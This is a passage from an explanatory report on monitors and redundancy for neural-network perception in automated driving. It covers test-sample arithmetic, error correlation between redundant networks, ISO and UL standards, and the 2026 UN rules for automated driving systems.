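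MetaSeg is especially likely to fail when the network does, because it uses the network's own scores, which look normal when the network is confidently wrong. A safety case should therefore use only a miss rate measured on the network's actual hazardous errors, in the conditions where the car will drive.

### How much testing a claim needs

A manufacturer might claim that its monitor misses fewer than 1% of hazardous errors. If the true share were exactly 1%, the chance of catching n independent errors in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so catching about 300 errors without a miss would support the claim with 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one, the manufacturer needs 473 errors in total. Supporting a weaker claim, that the monitor misses fewer than 10%, would take only 29 errors without a miss.

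The 300 errors have to be separate events, because 300 frames of the same shadow count as roughly one. If the network makes a hazardous error every 10,000 km, collecting 300 would take 3 million km of driving. People or other sensors would also have to find the errors without the monitor's help, since a collection of errors that the monitor flagged would contain no misses.

Proving that the whole perception system is safe through test driving alone is practically impossible. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses the 2019 rate for German traffic of 4 deaths per billion km, or one every 250 million km. By the same formula, a fleet would have to drive about 750 million km without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

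Gottschalk and colleagues assume that people will want automated cars to be at least ten times safer, and that perception errors may account for at most half of the remaining risk. These assumptions raise the distance to 750 million × 10 × 2 = 15 billion km. With one labelled image every 10 metres, the test would need 1.5 trillion images. At five minutes per image and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's annual economic output. This is their most favourable estimate, and the least favourable is more than 10,000 times higher. They acknowledge that the safety factors are rough guesses, but even without them the distance is 750 million km.

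### Redundancy and shared errors

Two independent perception systems would make the problem manageable. If the car fails only when both systems fail, and each fails with probability p, the car fails with probability p². The 15-billion-km target corresponds to a tolerable failure rate of 1 in 5 billion per kilometre, so each system would need a failure rate of only about 1 in 71,000, the square root of that figure. Testing both to that level takes around 520,000 km, or 52 million labelled images.

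This saving disappears quickly if the errors are correlated. For two systems with the same small failure probability p and a correlation of ρ between their errors, Gottschalk and colleagues give the combined probability as approximately

ρp + p²

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000. With no correlation, both systems fail together once in a million cases. With a correlation of 0.01, the joint failure rate is 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.000001 = 0.000011, or once in about 91,000 cases. With a correlation of 0.6, it is once in about 1,660, which is hardly better than the 1 in 1,000 for one system.

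The researchers measured such correlations on small pictures of letters and everyday objects, not on street scenes. Two networks trained on the same letters had an error correlation of 0.71. Giving them different training images lowered it to 0.58, while changing the network's design or starting values made almost no difference. Training the networks to make different mistakes reduced the correlation further, but strong versions of this training also made them less accurate.

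The networks made the most strongly correlated errors where they were most certain. On the half of the letters with the lowest entropy, the correlation was between 0.96 and 1.0, even for networks trained on separate images. Some of these apparent errors may be wrong labels in the test set, which would count against both networks at once. But the result fits the main worry about confidence-based monitors, that a second network is least likely to catch confident mistakes.

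Giving the networks different inputs helped most. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. This is encouraging for combining camera, radar and lidar, although the views came from a toy dataset, and real sensors could share more or fewer errors. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

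### Standards and the new UN rules

ISO 26262, the established car safety standard, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software fault. ISO 21448 instead covers cases where every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when a network classifies a white trailer as sky. Borg and colleagues describe ISO 21448 as still under development, but ISO published it later in 2022.

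The main aims of the process are to test the system in known hazardous situations and to find unknown ones. Developers add each new situation to the known list and change the system if the remaining risk is too high. Borg and colleagues point out that standards of this kind set general requirements and leave each company to decide how to collect the evidence and show that it is sufficient. For a segment monitor, the manufacturer would have to choose and justify the detection rate.

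ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including its safety after release. UL 4600, a US standard on safety cases for autonomous vehicles, calls for safety performance indicators. These are measurements from the field that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold. For the segment monitor, one indicator could be the share of hazardous errors that it failed to flag.

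On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible simulations and other test tools, and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. After release, manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting its performance, and the vehicles must record safety-relevant data.

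This monitoring covers how the vehicles perform over months of driving. The published summaries don't mention a component that rates the camera's output in real time, though such a component could supply some of the data. The rules exclude assisted driving, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so neither SMIRK nor Tesla's FSD (Supervised) would fall under them.

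Countries adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China aren't members and adopted the rules under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to recognize each other's approvals. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is drafting mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4.

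Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM gives a date about a month after adoption, while The Korea Herald quotes an official of the responsible UN working party who expected January 2027. The January 2027 date is more credible because it comes from a named official.

The requirement to match a competent human driver makes safety cases more important. No manufacturer can drive enough miles before release to prove that its vehicles meet this requirement, so manufacturers will have to rely on indirect evidence from simulations, track tests and limited trials, and explain why that evidence is enough.

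### Where an imperfect monitor still helps

A monitor that is too weak to support a safety case can still help improve a car, for example by collecting images that the network mislabels. Suppose the network mislabels the road at a tunnel exit once in every 100 passes, and a fleet drives through 10,000 times. A monitor that catches 60% of these errors would record about 60 examples, enough for engineers to notice the pattern and add similar images to the training data. False alarms take reviewers some time but don't affect the driving, because the car doesn't have to react to the monitor.

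Gottschalk and colleagues suggest using uncertainty estimates in a similar way, to select which recordings people should label for testing. The fleet would also have to save some random recordings, since recordings of a tunnel where the network is confidently wrong would never be flagged.

A monitor can also help set and enforce limits on where and when the car drives. SMIRK's autoencoder couldn't reject basic shapes when it received the whole image, but it showed promise at detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. A car could use this whole-image version to recognise when it has left its permitted conditions. If segment ratings on one road are regularly poor when the sun is low, the operator could exclude that road at those hours. This would require the ratings to be reliable on average, but not in every frame.

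The third use is as an extra safeguard alongside other sensors. Hawkins and colleagues note that a backup without machine learning may allow less demanding safety requirements for the network. Suppose a camera and a lidar system each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 cases, and their misses have the same correlation as in the digit experiment, 0.25. Both then miss it about once in 4,000 cases. If a monitor still caught 60% of these joint failures, the undetected rate would fall to about once in 10,000. It would probably catch fewer, because an obstacle that both sensors miss is likely to be difficult for the monitor too, but catching even a third would reduce the rate to about once in 6,000.
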